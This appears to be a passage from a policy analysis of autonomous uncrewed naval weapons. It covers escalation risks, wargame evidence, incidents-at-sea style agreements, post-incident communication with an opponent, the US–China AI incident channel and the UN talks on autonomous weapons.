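The Pentagon is building an organisation to bring such weapons into service faster. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September and has appointed a team, Project Agincourt, to set it up. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work. The team is to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and propose a commander by 7 January. None of the milestones Vincent lists is a standard for testing weapons.

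The memo describes the command's mission as rapidly building cheap uncrewed forces "while winning the cost exchange", which means destroying equipment worth more than the drones used. This is a sensible measure in a long war, and the project can test it with prices and hit rates, but it is a poor measure of crisis behaviour. If a $20,000 drone destroys a $2 million radar, that counts as a 100-to-1 win, even if nobody meant to attack the radar and the attack starts a war.

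The Senate committee's draft would create a similar command with special authority over testing, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). Putting testers and users together could make trials more realistic, because the people who write the scenarios would know how crews use the boats. But a commander whose success depends on fielding weapons quickly has a reason to accept weak evidence. An independent office should therefore keep the power to set the pass criteria for crisis tests and publish the results within the government.

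The command's legal basis is uncertain. The Air & Space Forces Association, which supports the Air Force and Space Force, argued in its *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) that the Senate's version would greatly complicate the development of uncrewed aircraft. By early December, support for the command in the defence act looked weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. According to the project's memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The command could then begin work in 2027 without the Senate's testing rules, and only the Pentagon's own directive would govern which weapons need review.

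## Operating near an opponent and handling incidents

Tests can show how A's boats behave, but not how B's government will react when one of them hits a fishing boat, strays into B's waters or opens fire. That reaction depends partly on whether anyone was aboard A's boat.

### How governments respond when a machine is involved

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes seven war games played by 28 people with military experience. In each game, a team of three to five acted as American planners at an air operations centre. A missile from a fictional country, Katunia, brought down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory, and the team had 30 minutes to propose a response. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The games were otherwise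 identical, and players were randomly assigned to teams.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred steps such as condemning Katunia at the United Nations, raising the alert level or flying farther from the border. If three of the seven teams would have favoured strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but seven teams and one scenario cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

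Three of the four drone teams worried about looking weak, as did two of the three other teams. Only teams that had lost people mentioned wanting to punish Katunia. One drone team showed restraint but threatened to strike if Katunia fired again. It also planned to escort future drones with fighter jets, which would have put pilots back within range of the same missiles.

Two real incidents between Russia and Turkey allow a similar comparison. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. A government can more easily ignore a lost drone because it has no dead or captured pilot to explain. But a lost crew does not always lead to an attack. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane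 in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States sent a large force to the region but did not strike.

Iran's downing of an American Global Hawk in June 2019 is often the main example of restraint. The drone cost $130 million, and President Trump said it made "a big, big difference" that nobody was in it. The World (2022) even credits the lack of a crew with preventing a wider war. But Trump still ordered a strike before cancelling it.

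The collision over the Black Sea in March 2023 fits both sides of the argument. The Russian pilots could harass the Reaper drone without risking an American life, and the United States responded by releasing the drone's video rather than retaliating militarily. But the lack of a crew may not have emboldened the pilots, since Chinese and Russian pilots have also flown dangerously close to crewed American aircraft.

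UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, shares The Forge's concern that drones make the use of force seem less risky. In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg largely agrees with Leys that drones make clashes more frequent but less intense. He also expects restraint to weaken as losses mount, and to weaken sooner in a country with few drones. If B sank one of A's boats each month, A would lose half its force in six months, and its government might respond quite differently to the sixth loss than to the first.

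RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, is closer to A's problem than these cases of remotely piloted drones because it used a war game with autonomous forces on the battlefield. The speed of those forces led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to calm things down. This was a single exploratory game, so it shows that these problems can occur but not how often.

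CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a less worrying finding from a set of randomised crisis games from 2023, in which players chose much the same strategies whatever level of AI their rival had. The two findings are compatible, because people can keep their usual strategy while their machines react too fast for that strategy to matter.

The evidence for restraint also doesn't cover the case where A needs it most, when one of A's uncrewed boats kills B's sailors. B's government may forgive the loss of an uncrewed boat, but the sailors' deaths are as great a loss to their families whether or not A's boat had a crew.

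### Agreed rules of encounter

The usual model for managing such encounters is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Their warships had often shadowed each other at close range, and some had collided. Under the agreement, ships must stay well clear of each other, and a ship watching another must not endanger it. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Each side reports collisions and similar incidents to the other through its naval attachés, and officers from both navies meet every year to review how the rules are working.

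These rules help captains distinguish routine harassment from preparation for an attack. If both navies normally keep their launchers pointed away from each other's ships, a launcher turned toward a ship is a much clearer warning. The yearly meetings also let officers complain about a reckless captain without turning each complaint into a diplomatic dispute.

The agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions but did not end them, according to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the former submarine officer Tom Shugart. In 1988, for instance, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. The United States and China signed similar agreements in 1998 and 2014, but their forces still have dangerous encounters. Such rules help governments that want to avoid a clash but cannot stop a government from provoking one, and Shugart doubts that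 they would have prevented the Black Sea collision of 2023.

Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 CNAS paper proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" along the same lines. Its main advantage is that each side can check compliance by watching. B can see how close A's boats come, how fast they move and where their launchers point, even though it can't read their software.

Software would need more exact rules than the ones from 1972, because a programmer needs a number for "well clear", while a captain can judge what it means in fog or in a crowded strait. Suppose two boats approach each other at a combined 20 metres a second. A minimum distance of 500 metres leaves 25 seconds before they could collide, while 2 kilometres leaves 100 seconds, enough for a person to call the other side on the radio. At the larger distance, A would lose some close-range surveillance of B's ships.

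If A's boats must always stay 2 kilometres from B's frigate, B could push all twelve off the shoal without firing a shot by steering the frigate straight at them. The rule should therefore require whichever vessel is closing the distance to keep clear, and let a boat that has stopped stay where it is. B could also approach repeatedly to learn how the boats react. A can limit what B learns by having the boats respond in the same simple way each time, such as slowing down and calling an officer.

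Rules last longer if breaking them hurts the side that breaks them. Horowitz and Scharre mention the rule that forces must accept surrender, which is partly self-enforcing because an enemy who cannot surrender will fight to the end. The old law on capturing merchant ships required a submarine to surface before attacking, which exposed it to gunfire, and navies abandoned the rule in the First World War. A rule that regularly got A's boats sunk would probably not last either.

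One possible rule is a "shoot-second" posture, in which autonomous systems fire only after someone fires at them. If navies A and B both adopt it and their software never makes a mistake, neither side's boats will start a fight. But suppose B's software mistakes a flare for a missile launch. B's boat would then fire at a boat that had not fired, and A's boat would fire back under the same rule. The rule is safer if a boat counts as fired at only after a person confirms that it has been hit. That means accepting the possible loss of a boat, which is reasonable when it has no crew.

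A country can also announce such a rule on its own, much as a driver might announce which side of the road they will use. This works if the other side also wants to avoid a crash. It carries less weight than an agreement because the country can drop it whenever it likes.

### Markings and signals

A and B could also use paint, flags, lights or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous each vessel is. B's captain might then know whether a person would answer a radio call to A's boat, and whether the boat could fire without human approval.

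B cannot check whether the marking is true. A fighter pilot who tips a wing to reveal the missiles underneath is showing real weapons, but a green light that means "an officer controls this boat" is only a claim. Shugart recommends building agreements on facts that the other side can verify, rather than on those it mostly cannot.

| B can usually check | B usually cannot check |
|---|---|
| Where a boat is and how it moves | Whether a person or software controls it |
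| Whether some types of boat carry weapons, and which | When its software would fire |
| Its lights, markings and broadcasts | Whether the vessel belongs to a navy or a contractor |
| Whether it keeps to the agreed rules in everyday encounters | How many small craft are in the area |

Even accurate markings can do harm. If a light identifies boats under remote control, B can use it to choose which links to jam. The light would also have to change whenever a boat switched modes, which may happen several times a day. Misunderstood markings could be worse than none, as Horowitz and Scharre note, since even crews have misread the modes of their own weapons. In a crisis, A could also switch all its boats to the "autonomous" light to frighten B, much as the players in the RAND game used autonomy settings to signal resolve.

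A signal for loss of control is more promising. Ships already show two red lights, one above the other, when they cannot manoeuvre properly, and other vessels keep away. Shugart proposes a similar signal for uncrewed systems that a navy has lost control of. The drawback for A is that B would learn from the signal that its jamming has worked, or that a boat is available to capture. B could also switch on the signal before ramming one of A's boats and call the collision an accident. To discourage this, the two sides could agree that a boat showing the signal must stop its engines, so that it could no longer complete an attack run. A broken boat might fail to stop, but one that speeds up while showing the signal would look very suspicious.

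### Closed areas

Keeping autonomous weapons out of the most dangerous places avoids some encounters. Horowitz and Scharre suggest excluding them from demilitarised zones, airliner routes and waters that two countries both claim. If A and B closed the water within 10 kilometres of the shoal to armed uncrewed boats, a boat that crossed the line at 15 metres a second would take about 11 minutes to reach the shoal. That is long enough for B to ask A what the boat is doing. The rule would not give B warning of missiles fired into the area by a boat outside the line.

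Such a rule is hardest to agree on in the places that most need it, because withdrawing boats can look like giving up a claim. A and B could add a sentence saying that the closure does not affect either side's claim, but their publics may not be convinced, and the first government to leave might face protests at home. B could also comply with the letter of the rule by replacing its uncrewed boats with crewed coast guard ships. A would then have to choose between breaking the rule and letting B take over the shoal. The agreement therefore also needs to limit crewed ships, even if it allows both sides a few.

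India and China's agreements limiting weapons along their border did not prevent the deadly clashes that began in 2020, but the soldiers mostly fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, which probably kept the number of deaths down. Cooperation on the border has continued to break down since then, according to Shugart.

### Advance notice

Under the 1972 agreement, each navy also warns mariners and pilots, usually three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger them. A could do the same before moving all twelve boats at once, giving the time, area and number of boats.

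The effect of a notice depends on how far B trusts it. Suppose that, without a system of notices, B would put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent when it saw A's boats gather. If A gives notice of 95 per cent of its drills but would also send a false notice before half of any attacks, a notice lowers B's estimate only to about 3 per cent. If the boats gather without notice, B's estimate rises to 34 per cent. That is above the 22 per cent at which A would fire first in the shoal example, and B may have a similar threshold. Once notices are routine, a clerical failure to send one could therefore cause a crisis.

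A can reduce that danger by letting B call and ask about any drill that lacks a notice. Notices also reveal A's plans, so A may leave out details such as the boats' routes. The worst abuse of a notice is to announce an exercise as cover for an attack. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it said its forces near the border were there for exercises. B should therefore treat a notice as a reason to look for other evidence, such as whether A has also moved ammunition and hospital supplies.

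### Starting with the easier steps

Shugart expects successful agreements to build on rules that navies already follow. He would begin with an American declaration, coordinated with allies and partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines, then make small changes to the US–China agreements and only later seek broader ones. The broader agreements would include radio frequencies on which crewed ships could contact uncrewed ones. Both sides would also promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft or blind the sensors these craft use to avoid collisions.

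Either side could suspend any of the measures except the nuclear one at any time. This makes them easier to accept, because a government does not have to trust them in a war. But as Shugart acknowledges, they may also lapse in the crisis they were meant to help with. A suspension by A could even add to the danger, since B might read it as the last step before an attack. A and B could require 48 hours' notice of any suspension. A government planning a surprise attack would ignore that requirement, but a merely nervous one would have two days to reconsider.

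### The first three days after an incident

Suppose that at 2 a.m. one of A's boats fires a missile at one of B's coast guard cutters and wounds three sailors. The boat was under weapons hold, so nobody had permission to attack the cutter. A's staff could work through these steps:

| Time since the shot | What A does |
|---|---|
| First 10 minutes | Stops attacks by every unit with the same software, turns the boats away from B's ships and offers the cutter help by radio |
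| 10 to 60 minutes | Copies the logs, records who was on watch and sends B a short first notice |
| 1 to 3 hours | Compares the logs with other ships' radar and decides what else to disclose |
| 3 to 6 hours | Sends a fuller message through both the military and the political channel |
| 6 to 24 hours | Takes steps that would be costly for a real attacker, such as withdrawing the boats |
| 1 to 3 days | Reports a first finding, corrects earlier mistakes and offers compensation |

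#### Stopping similar units

As with any suspected software fault, A should stop the other boats without waiting for a diagnosis, but leave their missile defence on. If one boat doesn't confirm the stop, A should tell B roughly where that boat is.

#### Preserving the logs

Restarting the faulty boat can erase the data in its memory, so engineers should first copy the boat's records, the frigate's console data, the radio recordings and the exact version of the software. If the boat has to stay at sea, the frigate should save everything the boat has already transmitted.

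A can also send B a hash of each log within the hour. A hash is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different code. If A later shows B the log, B can check that A has not altered it since sending the hash. Until then, the hash doesn't reveal the log's contents, and sending it takes almost no effort. The hash cannot rule out that A altered the log before sending it or that the boat recorded something false.

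#### Deciding what to tell the opponent

A should limit the first notice to what it knows and not guess at the cause. The notice could give the time and place of the shot, state that no officer had authorised it, explain what the other boats are doing and name an officer B can call. Iran denied for three days that it had shot down flight PS752, and once it admitted doing so, outsiders had good reason to doubt the rest of its account. Even an honest mistake in the first notice could damage A's credibility in much the same way.

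Full disclosure has risks too. If A explains that a certain radar pattern caused the boat to fire, B could use that pattern to trigger the fault again. A can describe the type of fault and withhold the details until it has corrected the software. Lawyers may advise against admitting responsibility because B could demand compensation, but paying it would cost far less than a war.

#### Using the channel

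The message should go to B's fleet commander and to B's government at about the same time, in the same words. If only one of them receives it, the other may retaliate before the news is passed on. Both sides should test the lines regularly, so that they find any numbers that no longer work before an incident, and keep translators on call at all hours.

#### Making the explanation believable

A government that had attacked on purpose might also call it an accident, so the claim alone is weak evidence. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the shot was deliberate. If every government would claim an accident after a real one, and 80 per cent would do so after a deliberate attack, the claim lowers B's estimate only to 44 per cent. If A also withdraws all its boats beyond missile range, which 90 per cent of governments would do after an accident but only 10 per cent after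 a deliberate attack, B's estimate falls to about 8 per cent.

The withdrawal is convincing because it would ruin an attack if A were planning one, and B can watch it on its own radar. The risk is that B could occupy the shoal while A's boats are away. A can limit that risk by leaving its crewed frigate in place and promising to keep the boats away for only 24 hours. A can also give B radar data that includes minutes when B's own radar was tracking the same boats. If the two records match for those minutes, B has more reason to believe the rest of the data.

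B should also check its own evidence. In August 1964, bad weather and false radar returns convinced the crews of American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking them. The attack appears to have been imaginary, but the United States used it to justify a much larger role in the Vietnam War. B can be sure from its three wounded sailors that something hit the cutter, but it still has to establish whose missile it was.

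A will find it harder to persuade B a second time. If A blames faulty software for three attacks in a year, B will reasonably conclude either that A is lying or that the boats are too dangerous to have nearby. In either case, A should expect B to demand that the boats be removed.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 and 26 September 2026, after a summit in Washington. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House refers to "SI incidents" and China to "AI incidents". The two governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

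The channel still lacked most of the details it needed to be useful. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November neither government had published who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. Nor had they announced a separate date for the November exchange. Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where they reached their loosely worded understanding about human involvement in military decisions. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

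The planned US-China AI incident channel may not be meant for weapons. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described it as a way to report serious incidents involving either country's AI models. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly discussed cyber incidents, such as an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country or accidentally shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both governments would first need rules requiring AI companies to report incidents to them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought that leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems. An uncrewed boat that fires by mistake does not clearly fit any of these categories.

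The talks between the two countries' armed forces would be a better place to discuss such a boat. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that a military working group on crisis communication first met on 2 and 3 November in Washington, and that the governments have agreed to finish a memorandum on the subject. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreements.

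China's record with hotlines is a reason for caution. It suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have rarely used it. Shugart thinks China treats such links as a reward for good behaviour, whereas the United States sees them as most useful when relations are worst. A channel with a fixed list of reportable incidents might be more likely to survive a quarrel, because calls would be routine and would not look like favours. For uncrewed boats, the list could include any shot fired near the other side, any entry into its waters and any armed boat out of control for over 30 minutes.

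### Wider rules

#### The 2023 Political Declaration

The broadest voluntary rules are in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but not China or Russia. It calls for rigorous testing, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, training against automation bias, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version also called for human control over decisions on nuclear use, but the final version did not.

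The declaration is not legally binding and includes no inspections. It mostly covers how a country develops and manages its own AI, so two captains could not use it to decide how far apart to stay. But an official who wants more tests can cite it within their government as a promise the country has already made.

#### The UN talks

UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. After more than a decade of discussion, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026). That question went to a review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November 2026.

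Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Russia's objections to procedure had already forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom.

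The conference compromised by giving the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and urged governments to respond to the 163 states that had backed negotiations the month before in a UN General Assembly committee.

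Even the treaty the Red Cross wants would leave much of the escalation problem unsolved. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest. A's boats target ships rather than people, so a predictable one would probably remain legal with some limits. It could still start a war by sinking B's frigate while working as designed.

#### A binding treaty or voluntary practice

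One argument for a treaty is that voluntary rules are easy to change. A new government can withdraw a declaration in a day, while leaving a treaty usually requires advance notice and is politically damaging. A treaty can also help a government refuse when its own armed forces ask to loosen the rules because a rival might loosen its own. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent because governments agreed to ban those weapons before any army had used them widely. But armies gave up little by renouncing them, whereas drones that can keep fighting through jamming are already valuable in Ukraine.

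Shugart thinks large numbers of autonomous weapons at sea and in the air are probably inevitable, and that governments should therefore focus on how these weapons behave. Countries that want a ban could negotiate one outside the convention, where Russia would have no veto, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty. In 2025 five European countries that felt threatened by Russia, including Poland and Finland, began to leave it. A binding rule can also fail when members come to believe it endangers them.

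The hardest objection is that software is hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, and building new ones in secret takes months. But a navy could replace a boat's code the day after an inspection with a version that needs no officer's approval. Navies would also resist showing a rival the code that controls their weapons, because the rival could learn how to defeat them.

Watching B's boats can sometimes show A that B has broken the rule that an officer must approve each shot, but it cannot prove that B is complying. If a boat returns fire half a second after a launch, no officer approved that shot. If it waits 20 seconds, A learns little, because software can easily wait that long. Tamper-resistant records of each approval would be stronger evidence, though B could still have a program press the approval button or use a sailor who approves everything.

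Poor verification matters less for rules a state would follow anyway. A state that would keep a person in charge of attacks on ships whatever its opponent did, because it fears accidents, loses nothing by promising to do so. It needs much better proof of its opponent's compliance before giving up something it would need in a war, such as the ability to fight through jamming. Horowitz and Scharre add that democracies may be more exposed to cheating, since their bureaucracies tend to make them keep the agreements they sign.

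For two navies operating around a shoal, rules about visible behaviour are the better place to start, because each side can check compliance every day and negotiators could agree on the rules without settling what counts as an autonomous weapon. A treaty could make such rules binding, for example by requiring every armed uncrewed vessel to keep a set distance from another country's crewed ships, whether a person or software was steering it. Radar records would show whether a vessel had come too close, so inspectors would not need to see its code.
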